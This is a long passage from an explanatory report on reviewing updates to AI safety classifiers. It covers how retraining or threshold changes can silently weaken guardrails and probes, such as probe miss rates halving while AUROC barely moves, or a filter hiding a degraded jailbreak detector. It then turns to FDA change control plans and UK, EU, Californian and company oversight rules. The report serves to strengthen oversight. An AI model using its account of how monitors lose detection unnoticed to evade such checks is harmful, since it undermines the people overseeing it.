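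One remedy is to keep the meaning of the scores constant across versions. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco's AI security group. At each release, the developer runs the new version on a large sample of harmless traffic and fits a conversion from raw scores to a fixed scale. On that scale, a threshold of 0.3 always flags about 1% of harmless items, 0.5 flags 0.1%, and 0.7 flags 0.01%, so customers can keep the same thresholds each time the model is retrained. In a test on credit card fraud data, the false positive rates at 0.3 and 0.5 were within 2.3% of their targets (for example, 1.023% instead of 1%).

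Recalibration uses only harmless items, so it doesn't prevent the miss rate from rising. Berlin notes that a detector that had stopped catching anything at low false positive rates would still fit the same scale. A customer would see a steady number of flags and might reasonably conclude that the update had changed nothing. Recalibration is worth doing, but it removes one of the few visible signs that a classifier has changed.

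### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues describe a problem they call entanglement. A machine learning model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one can alter how the model uses the rest. They summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs.

Retraining a classifier to catch one threat can also change how well it handles other content. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive retrainings of a production guardrail at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, each aimed at one new threat. The fourth trained it to catch requests that help people gamble. Its F1 score on that threat, a measure out of 100 that falls with both misses and false positives, rose from 60.0 to 98.6. On OpenAIM, a general moderation benchmark unrelated to the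 update's purpose, F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8, while on another, CHi-S, it rose from 89.2 to 92.4. Sangfor had added the gambling examples to its earlier training data, so the fall wasn't simply the result of discarding old data.

Components can also be entangled with each other. Suppose a developer puts a simple filter in front of the classifier to block any request that contains a well-known jailbreak prompt. The classifier's weights and threshold stay the same, but it no longer receives those requests. Six months later the developer retrains it on recent traffic, which contains no examples of that jailbreak, and the new version is much worse at detecting it. Nobody notices, because the filter still blocks the prompt. Then an engineer removes the filter as redundant, citing an old test in which the classifier caught 95% of these requests. A reviewer who looked only at the component being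 changed could approve all three changes.

A filter can also change a verdict immediately by altering the text that reaches the classifier. Many systems fetch documents and place them next to a question to help answer it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compared guardrails' verdicts on the same harmful questions with and without such documents. It ran a similar comparison for replies, which produced enough changed verdicts for the researchers to label 30 by hand for each guardrail. An engineer may see adjusting the number of fetched documents as a change to search quality, but it also changes the classifier's input.

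Sculley and colleagues also warn that improving one part of a combined system can make the whole less accurate. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and later monitoring catches 40 of those, so 10 escape both. A retrained version misses only 40, but they are subtler and monitoring catches just 15, so 25 escape both. Overall protection gets worse despite the better classifier because the two layers now miss more of the same requests.

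The clearest measurements of entanglement come from probes, which are lightweight classifiers that read a guarded model's internal activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the guarded model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 tests covering 16 updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

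The largest rise in the false positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Across the million requests in the example, that would mean about 151,000 blocked harmless requests instead of 10,000, and the developer would hear about it within the hour. The one fall in the rate is more worrying. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false positives fell to about a twentieth of their former level, so the update would have looked like an improvement to anyone watching complaints, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

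AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, would not have revealed either failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. It changed by at most 0.006 across the 18 tests, and in the Mistral case where detection halved, it went from 0.978 to 0.973. Most of the damage came from changes in the average and spread of the scores for harmless prompts.

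Eight of the eleven large changes came from a first set of nine tests, in most of which the guarded model went from a raw text predictor to a chat model. The other three came from a second set of nine, which covered later releases and training steps of models that already followed instructions. A company updating its chatbot is more likely to be making the second kind of update. But the researchers formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so it's unclear from these results whether the kind of update made the difference.

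Researchers disagree about what a developer should do after the guarded model is updated. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) argues that every such update should require retraining the classifiers that read the model's internal representations. Its evidence comes from artificial drift added to those representations. Shire and Kim used real updates and found that a refitted probe ranked prompts only slightly better than the old one. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests in their first set.

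If the guarded model is a new version of the same model, a new threshold may be enough to restore the probe's false positive rate. A guarded model trained from scratch has activations unrelated to the old model's, so it needs a new probe. In both cases the developer still has to measure the miss rate, which requires harmful prompts.

### Can retraining be a replacement in kind?

A replacement in kind meets the original design specification, so it needs no management of change review. Like the 11 bar trip, a threshold change doesn't qualify as one, because the approved setting is part of the specification.

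Retraining can seem more like a replacement in kind than moving a threshold does if the classifier's specification is incomplete. Suppose a developer specifies a classifier that misses at most 5% of a harmful test set and flags at most 1% of harmless traffic. Both versions in the 950-of-1,000 example could meet this specification, so the new one would count as a replacement in kind despite its 30 new misses. Like the pressure sensor specification that left out response time, this one omits something the barrier's performance depends on, namely which harmful requests the classifier catches.

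Retraining can change a classifier's decisions even when only the random seed, the number that determines the starting values for training, is different. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly and varied only the seed. The classifiers had similar average accuracy, but the decision on about 30% of items depended on the seed. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of these items. The 30% figure covers disagreement across the whole group of classifiers, so any two of them would disagree on fewer items.

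A stricter specification could require the new version to repeat the old one's decision on every item of a large test set. It would reject nearly all retrainings, including the good ones, and still cover only the items in the set. A larger test set would not solve the underlying problem. Sculley and colleagues observe that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they can't express the behaviour they want in ordinary software logic. An engineer can list the properties that matter in a relief valve, but nobody can do the same for harmful requests, which is why a classifier has to be trained.

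Retraining should therefore never count as a replacement in kind, however small the change to the data. The exemption does cover some routine work, such as copying the weights to a new server while keeping the same threshold, inputs and fallback. The developer can check the copy by scoring a few thousand stored requests on both machines and confirming that the results match, apart from rounding. Compressing the weights to make the classifier faster doesn't qualify, because it changes the numbers that produce the scores.

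Acting on this conclusion would slow down anyone who retrains often. Sangfor's system handled 14 new threats in two months, typically taking 16 to 24 hours for each, including about two hours of human work. A review like the ones chemical plants carry out could easily take longer than the retraining, and the old version would keep missing the new threat until the review was finished.

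## How do the FDA's predetermined change control plans approve updates in advance?

A developer could avoid this delay by completing the review before anyone needs the update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without seeking authorisation again.

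### Why retraining a medical device is slow

Most devices that carry more than a low risk need FDA authorisation before sale, and there are three main routes to it. Under the 510(k) pathway, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The De Novo pathway is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but whose risks are manageable. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

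The FDA authorises a device as it stood at the time of the review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains when a later change needs a new submission. A 510(k) device needs one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule for PMA devices is stricter and, with some exceptions, requires one for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer documents smaller changes in its own records. This distinction works much like the exemption for replacements in kind at chemical plants, except that an outside agency reviews the large changes.

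Hospitals keep producing new data, and retraining a device's machine-learning model on it might well reduce false alarms. But retraining can change any of the model's outputs, so it will often count as a significant change under the rules. The manufacturer must then either file a new submission each time or keep selling a model it knows how to improve. Leaving the model unchanged also carries a safety risk, because patients and hospital equipment change over time.

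### From a discussion paper to section 515C

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* presents the proposal as a response to the burden of follow-on submissions. In December 2022, Congress wrote these plans into law by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

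Section 515C applies to devices in general. The FDA published draft guidance on writing a plan for an AI device in April 2023 and finalized it on December 4, 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version stayed close to the draft. The most noticeable difference was the title, which now covered all AI and not just machine learning.

The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), seems to differ from the December text mainly in its political references. The FDA Group (2025) reported in *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency had removed mentions of Biden-era AI policy. It probably removed the passages in the December text where it had described the guidance as consistent with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an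 AI Bill of Rights and had taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order.

The procedure in the August text looks unchanged from the December version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan and the same six example scenarios in the August text, and the page numbers it gives for the flowchart and the scenarios match the December version.

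The FDA's guidance isn't binding. Its use of "should" indicates a recommendation, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law.

In 2023, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. The EU AI Act has its own rule on changes that a provider determines in advance. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt the plans.

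### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For example, "Retrain the model on recordings from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, without losing more than 3 percentage points of sensitivity" is much closer to what the agency wants than "Improve the model", which is too vague to test.

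In the description, the manufacturer also explains how the updates will reach patients. Software may apply them automatically, or people may review and install them. Every device may get the same version, or each hospital may get one adapted to its own patients, in which case the manufacturer has to say which local conditions justify the difference. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device. The FDA is willing to consider devices that learn continuously, but it suggests that their manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go.

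The modification protocol comes next and describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, and writing it is probably most of the work of preparing a plan.

The first part of the protocol covers data management. Developers use training data to build the model, tuning data to choose between candidate versions, and test data to measure the final result. The FDA wants manufacturers to keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and generally to collect it at different hospitals from the training and tuning data. Otherwise a model could score well by learning the quirks of one hospital's machines. Manufacturers must also explain in the protocol how they will establish the right answer for each case, known as the reference standard. If this comes from clinicians' opinions, the FDA asks how many clinicians will take part, how they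 are qualified, what information they will see and how the manufacturer will settle disagreements.

The retraining component specifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a date, or a sign that the incoming data has drifted. A manufacturer that also wants to change the model's architecture, for example by adding layers to a neural network, has to justify this separately.

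The manufacturer commits to the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for performance evaluation before it has a new model to test. The FDA asks it to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against small approved changes adding up to a large drift. The evaluation also has to cover specifications that the change wasn't meant to affect, which should catch side effects like those of Sangfor's gambling update.

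Update procedures cover everything after the tests, including how the new version reaches the devices, what the manufacturer tells users and how it will monitor performance. One of the FDA's suggested questions is whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling an update back. If a plan has several changes, a traceability table can match each one to its methods for data, retraining, testing and release. A reviewer can then see at once if a change has no test.

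The last part of the plan, the impact assessment, weighs benefits against risks. The manufacturer compares the device with each change to the unchanged device, discusses possible harm and bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol would catch them. The manufacturer must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a plan for skin lesion software might allow both new cameras and retraining for darker skin. Each change might pass its own test, but if all the new training images came from the old camera, nobody would know how well the software reads darker skin through a new one.

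The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device. If it finds problems that the manufacturer can't resolve, it may authorise the device if the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to need a new marketing submission, because a manufacturer that could rewrite its own acceptance criteria would effectively be approving its own updates.

### Which changes suit a plan

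The guidance lists three kinds of change that may be suitable for a plan. A manufacturer might retrain a model to improve its measured performance, using the same type of input from the same patient population. It might extend the device to new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner, or make limited additions to the inputs, such as the patient's age. Or it might adapt the device to a subgroup of its existing patients once there is enough data on them.

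All of these leave the device doing the job the FDA authorised. A plan can't include a new intended use. The FDA is also wary of changes to the indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions the device is for, because it would struggle to judge most of these in advance. It allows for a few exceptions, such as specifying use with an additional device. Whether a change is suitable also depends on risk, so a change that suits a plan for one device may not suit a plan for another.

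The guidance includes six hypothetical devices, each with changes on both sides of the line. Five of them are in the table.

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, site by site | The same retraining, but with a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
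| Ultrasound assistant | Detecting shoulder abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Finding more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Cancer imaging system | Processing images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy | Use on a new patient population, or with a different drug dose |

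The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan listed the change, and the manufacturer tested the retrained model but could not use the reference standard it had promised. The new standard might have been as good or better, but the FDA had reviewed only the old one.

### A patient monitor from start to finish

The sixth device is software for intensive care units. It takes signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and sounds an alarm when its model detects a pattern that occurs when a patient starts to become unstable. In its plan, the manufacturer includes retraining the model on more data, which it expects will reduce false alarms.

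A retrained model could raise fewer false alarms by raising fewer alarms of every kind. The plan therefore also limits the loss of sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the device detects. It sets a non-inferiority margin, and the test must rule out any loss larger than that margin. The guidance writes the baseline sensitivity as y% and the margin as z%. Suppose the baseline is 90%, the margin is 3 percentage points, and the original device raises 10 false alarms per patient per day.

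The plan for this change might look like this, with invented details that answer the guidance's main questions:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the same model on the same signals, at most once a year, with one version for all hospitals that staff install by hand |
| Data management | Collect recordings from 20 hospitals and seal those from another five for testing; three clinicians mark each real episode without seeing the model's output |
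| Retraining | Retrain after collecting 50,000 hours of new recordings; only the model's weights may change |
| Performance evaluation | Show a statistically significant fall in false alarms, and show with 95% confidence limits that sensitivity is at least 87% |
| Update procedures | Tell hospitals the new figures, revise the instructions, monitor missed episodes and restore the old version if they rise |
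| Impact assessment | Staff may respond faster if fewer alarms are false, but the model may miss more episodes, perhaps mostly in one group of patients, so report sensitivity for each group |

The FDA authorises the device with this plan. A year later the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 real episodes from the sealed hospitals. It detects 895, a sensitivity of 89.5%, and false alarms fall to 6 per patient per day, which is a statistically significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is:

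89.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) = 89.5% ± 1.9 points

This gives a range from 87.6% to 91.4%. The lower end is above 87%, so the update passes. For simplicity, the calculation treats the original device's 90% as exactly known. The manufacturer doesn't need a new submission, but it revises the labelling, tells users and files the evidence in its quality system, the set of procedures and records that the FDA requires it to keep.

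With 179 detections in 200 episodes, the sensitivity would also have been 89.5%, but the interval would have run from 85.3% to 93.7%. The update would have failed because the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than 3 points. A manufacturer with too little test data can't pass an update on a good measured sensitivity alone.

The 3-point margin allows some loss of sensitivity. With enough test data, a model with a true sensitivity of 88% would pass, even though it misses 20 more episodes in every 1,000 than the original device at 90%. The FDA's example measures the margin from the original device, so the next update can't lose another 3 points. If each update only had to stay within 3 points of the previous one, three updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 81%, although gradual decline is harder to detect in practice than this arithmetic suggests.

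In the guidance's second scenario for the same device, the manufacturer retrains the model to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the new model can also predict instability before it begins. To add this ability to the device's indications for use, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions of a future state.

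A prediction is much harder to assess than an alarm at onset. The manufacturer would have to decide how far ahead of the event a warning can come and still count as correct. It would also have to decide how to score an alarm after which staff treat the patient and nothing happens, since this could be either a false alarm or a success. The tests that the FDA approved for the original alarm would not settle these questions.

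### Failed tests and deviations

The FDA wants each protocol to state what happens when a test fails. If the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change. It can try again if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a corrupted set of recordings.

Retesting could let a worse model pass by luck. In the monitor example, a model that had lost exactly 3 points would pass about 1 time in 40. If the manufacturer found reasons to discount each failure and ran five tests on fresh data, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about 12%. If the tests reused the same data, developers would also gradually learn what the test contains. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts.

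A manufacturer deviates from its plan when it doesn't or can't follow it, for example by releasing a version that missed its acceptance criteria. In most cases, the manufacturer must send the FDA a new submission before releasing such a change. If an update fails and the manufacturer doesn't release it, that isn't a violation. Manufacturers can also skip a planned change, or send the FDA a new submission for it instead of using the plan.

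If the manufacturer goes ahead anyway, the deviation would generally make its device "adulterated" and "misbranded". Here, these legal terms mean that the manufacturer has broken its conditions of sale, whether or not anything is physically wrong with the product. Federal law prohibits the sale of such devices across state lines, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction. The FDA encourages a manufacturer that thinks its deviation is minor to discuss it with the agency first.

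A PCCP is stricter than the OSHA rule, which leaves approval to the company. The manufacturer still does the testing and decides whether the results pass, but it can't loosen the test afterwards.

### What users find out

A doctor who has learned when to trust a device needs to know when it changes. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling from the start that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users expect updates. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data and tests behind it, and the device's current performance. It shouldn't describe planned changes before the manufacturer makes them, because this could mislead users about the version they are using.

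In the guidance, the FDA also lists questions that manufacturers may find harder to answer, and it doesn't prescribe the answers. One is whether a hospital can read the new labelling before it installs an update, and whether it can refuse the update. Another is whether the manufacturer will run old patient data through the new model, if it can, and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters for their care.

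Anyone outside the hospital has to rely on the public summary that accompanies the authorisation. The FDA recommends that the summary outline the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will be informed, but the manufacturer can leave out trade secrets.

### Few devices have a plan

Manufacturers have been slow to adopt predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

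The researchers also checked whether public information about each plan described the three parts in the guidance and a notification plan, which the guidance includes in the update procedures.

| Element | Share of plans that publicly reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Notification plan | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures describe public reporting, so an element missing from a summary may still be in the file that the FDA reviewed. The element most often missing is the impact assessment, where outsiders would look for the risks that the manufacturer foresaw.

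Among the plans that described how users would learn of updates, 70% relied at least partly on the labelling or instructions for use. A third included notices in the device's interface, 30% included written messages sent directly to users, and 18% included release notes. Just over half included two or more methods. The reliance on labelling is a little worrying because a busy nurse is more likely to see a notice on the screen than a revised instruction manual.

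Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, which counts against the explanation that only large or experienced companies can manage it. They conclude that "unidentified barriers" remain.

Timing may partly explain the low uptake. The first authorised plan in the study dates from the third quarter of 2023, and the final guidance did not appear until December 2024, nearly two years into the three-year study period. Devices can take years to develop, so many in the sample were probably well advanced before it was clear what a good plan should look like. If this is the main reason, uptake should rise among devices authorised from 2026 onwards.

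The work of writing a plan may also deter manufacturers. The manufacturer has to design the data collection, the tests and the release process for a model that it may not build for years, and a weak plan can prompt questions from the FDA during review of the device. The plan saves no work until the manufacturer makes a change that it covers. If writing the plan takes as much work as two ordinary submissions, the manufacturer has to retrain more than twice to come out ahead. Many manufacturers may not intend to retrain that often.

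The narrow scope of these plans could further discourage manufacturers from using them. Companies often want to add a new function to a device or claim a new capability for it, which a plan usually can't cover. A manufacturer that expects to file a new submission for its next major feature may prefer to hold its retraining updates and include them in that submission.

These explanations could all be true, and a count of authorised plans can't distinguish between them. The count also doesn't show how often manufacturers used their plans, because a plan used for ten updates and a plan never used each count once.

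### What the FDA gives up by approving early

One objection to a PCCP is that the FDA approves updated models before they are trained. It reviews evidence about the original device and the manufacturer's commitment to test each update in a specified way. If that test is poor, for example because the sealed test data lacks a type of patient who later becomes common, the same flaw affects the evaluation of every update under the plan.

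Under an authorised plan, the manufacturer must still produce and keep the same information it would have submitted to the FDA without one. Because the plan fixes the criteria early, the manufacturer also cannot wait to see its results and then emphasise the measure on which the new model happened to do best.

Still, nobody at the FDA normally has to look at the results before patients encounter the new version. When the manufacturer next files a submission, the FDA asks for a summary of the updates so far but doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. A mistake in the manufacturer's judgement could therefore last for years unless monitoring or an inspection reveals it.

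The law blocks one way such a mistake could spread to other devices. A competitor that uses the device as the predicate for its own 510(k) must compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Another fair objection is that the plans handle unforeseen changes badly. A manufacturer can write acceptance criteria only for changes it has thought of, and a useful result can fall outside them, as happened with the monitor that learned to predict instability. Loosening the rules would make the plans more attractive, but the FDA would then be approving changes whose risks neither it nor the manufacturer had examined. According to the guidance, committing to more thorough tests may support a broader set of changes. That seems a better way to widen a plan's scope than describing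 the changes more vaguely.

A pass mark is much harder to set in advance for generative AI that gives advice in free text, because a retrained version may word every answer differently. An alarm either sounds or doesn't, so a manufacturer can count its errors, as it could for a safety classifier's flags. Most of the plans behind the current guidance were for machine learning devices. In a discussion paper issued in August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

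## Which laws and company policies already require review of a classifier change?

No regulator approves updates to a chatbot's safety classifier the way the FDA approves updates to medical devices. The nearest equivalents are general laws on online services and AI models, and AI companies' own promises. None of the laws covered here lists retraining or a threshold change as a trigger for review. Whether an update creates a duty depends mostly on what service the classifier protects and how much the update changes the risk.

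### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK has the clearest rule. Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires search services and services where users can share content with each other to assess the risk of illegal content before they make a "significant change" to any part of how the service is designed or run. A parallel duty covers risks to children. The provider carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need the regulator's approval.

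The regulator, Ofcom, explains what counts as a significant change in its *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles*. A very minor or routine change shouldn't need a new assessment, but one that materially affects how well the provider's existing measures reduce illegal content very likely will. Providers should also consider whether the change involves a different approach to content moderation or makes offences easier to commit. The size of the service matters too, because a fairly minor change on a large service can affect many people.

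In the earlier threshold example, the new setting raised misses from 5 to 10 in every 100 harmful requests. If those requests sought illegal content, the doubling would be hard to call immaterial, so the provider should assess the change before making it. The retrained classifier is a harder case because it caught 950 of 1,000 harmful items both before and after the update, so a provider could argue that nothing material had changed. But if its 30 new misses were all variations on one jailbreak, the update would have made offending easier, which is a factor Ofcom tells providers to consider.

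Ofcom's examples include adding a new machine learning model to a recommender system, the software that chooses what users see, but not retraining a moderation classifier. The closest example is a recommender change that on-platform testing shows could significantly affect illegal harm. By analogy, a bad test result for a retrained classifier should lead to a risk assessment before release.

Many chatbots fall outside the Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't regulate a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Adding web search can therefore bring a chatbot under the Act even if its model and classifiers don't change.

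To close this gap, the government opened a consultation on December 8 about using a new power to bring more AI services under the Act (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament that year. Ofcom can fine companies that break the rules up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

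Even then, the duty would cover only some of what AI companies' classifiers block. The assessment concerns illegal content, such as terrorist material, child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide. The duty would clearly cover a classifier that blocks instructions for fraud, but it may not cover one that blocks advanced but lawful virology questions as a precaution against biological weapons.

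### Three EU rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires some risk assessments in advance, but under narrower conditions. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before deploying "functionalities" that are likely to have a critical impact on the risks they have identified. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The article does not apply to a chatbot that has too few users or is neither a platform nor a search engine.

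Neither a new threshold nor a new set of weights for an existing classifier is a functionality in the ordinary sense of the word, though replacing the entire moderation system might be. The impact must also be critical, which seems a stricter test than Ofcom's "significant". The annual assessment still has to cover content moderation, one of five factors that PPC Land's *Systemic risk* lists from Article 34(2), so an assessor would eventually look at the classifier, perhaps after several more updates.

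The AI Act has a rule closer to the FDA's plans, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 43(4) of the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

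Most safety classifiers aren't high-risk systems under the Act. Its high-risk category for AI safety components covers those in certain regulated products, such as machinery, and in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. A general chatbot's classifier falls outside that category. But a classifier can still matter as part of a larger high-risk system. For example, if a recruitment tool uses one to catch discriminatory assessments of applicants, retraining the classifier could affect the whole tool's accuracy or risk controls. If the provider hadn't planned for that, the tool might need a new conformity assessment.

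The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the relevant document for the most capable general models. Companies sign it voluntarily, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did that year, and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a signatory to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risk is acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

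A weakened classifier could undermine the justification. If a company's case for releasing a model depends on blocking 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, a change that cuts the figure to 80% plainly affects that case. It is less clear when the company must update its report. The code requires the update before release if the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, and otherwise within a reasonable time. A cautious signatory would finish the report before releasing a new version of the classifier, but because a classifier is usually separate from the model it guards, a company could argue that it may release the new version first and revise the report later.

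### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, among other duties. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

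A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A fine-tuned classifier isn't normally a frontier model itself. The law largely leaves large developers to decide whether changing a classifier makes the model it guards "substantially modified", but their frameworks must explain how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report.

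A company can therefore create its own legal duty. If its framework requires a safety review before a classifier's threshold is raised, skipping the review could violate the law, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework doesn't mention thresholds, the law doesn't require that review. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although they must still describe how they apply mitigations and assess whether those are adequate.

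A promise to re-test classifiers would be much easier for California to enforce if Anthropic put it in its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the compliance framework, published in December 2025, is the company's framework for SB 53. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### What the companies have promised

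Anthropic's most detailed description of classifier updates is in an October 2024 plan that it called non-binding. The plan, on Anthropic's policy page, provides for regular updates using data from monitoring, red-teaming and rewards for reported jailbreaks. The planned response to a new jailbreak includes "rapid retraining, validation, and testing of classifiers". The plan does not specify who approves an update or what the pass mark is, and it does not mention testing whether the retrained classifier still catches older attacks.

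The same plan is stricter about computer security, calling for mandatory review of production code and security-team review of infrastructure changes. Those controls mainly protect the model's weights from theft. They might catch a faulty deployment script for a classifier, but a code reviewer has no particular reason to notice that new classifier weights miss more harmful requests than the old ones.

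Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied on Risk Reports, which assess the risks of all its deployed models and their safeguards. It publishes a report every three to six months and shares it with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. External reviewers may also examine it. In May, Anthropic refined how it updates risk assessments for individual models between reports. A regular report can reveal a weakened safeguard, but several updates could reach users before the next report is due, since Anthropic made three rounds of changes to Fable 5's safeguards in twelve weeks.

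OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could require review of some classifier changes. The April 2025 version requires a Safeguards Report for models with dangerous capabilities, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before deployment. The process also applies when a significant change in deployment conditions leaves an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". The framework's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant features. A much higher threshold on a biology classifier might well qualify, since the report would then describe stronger protection than the model has. Routine retraining probably wouldn't, unless testing showed a serious loss. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, still includes blocking safeguards in its account of how the company manages deployed models.

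The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The company can later update the safety case and the safeguards, for example in response to red-teaming. The framework doesn't specifically require a second approval when a classifier changes, but if the original case relied on the classifier, it would be odd to weaken the classifier without updating the case.

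These voluntary company policies change often, and a company can loosen its rules as well as tighten them. Anthropic's policy page lists eight versions since September 2023, four of them from 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have revised their wording since 2025.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent external auditor should each check that the controls work as intended. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three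 and make sure the problems they find get fixed.

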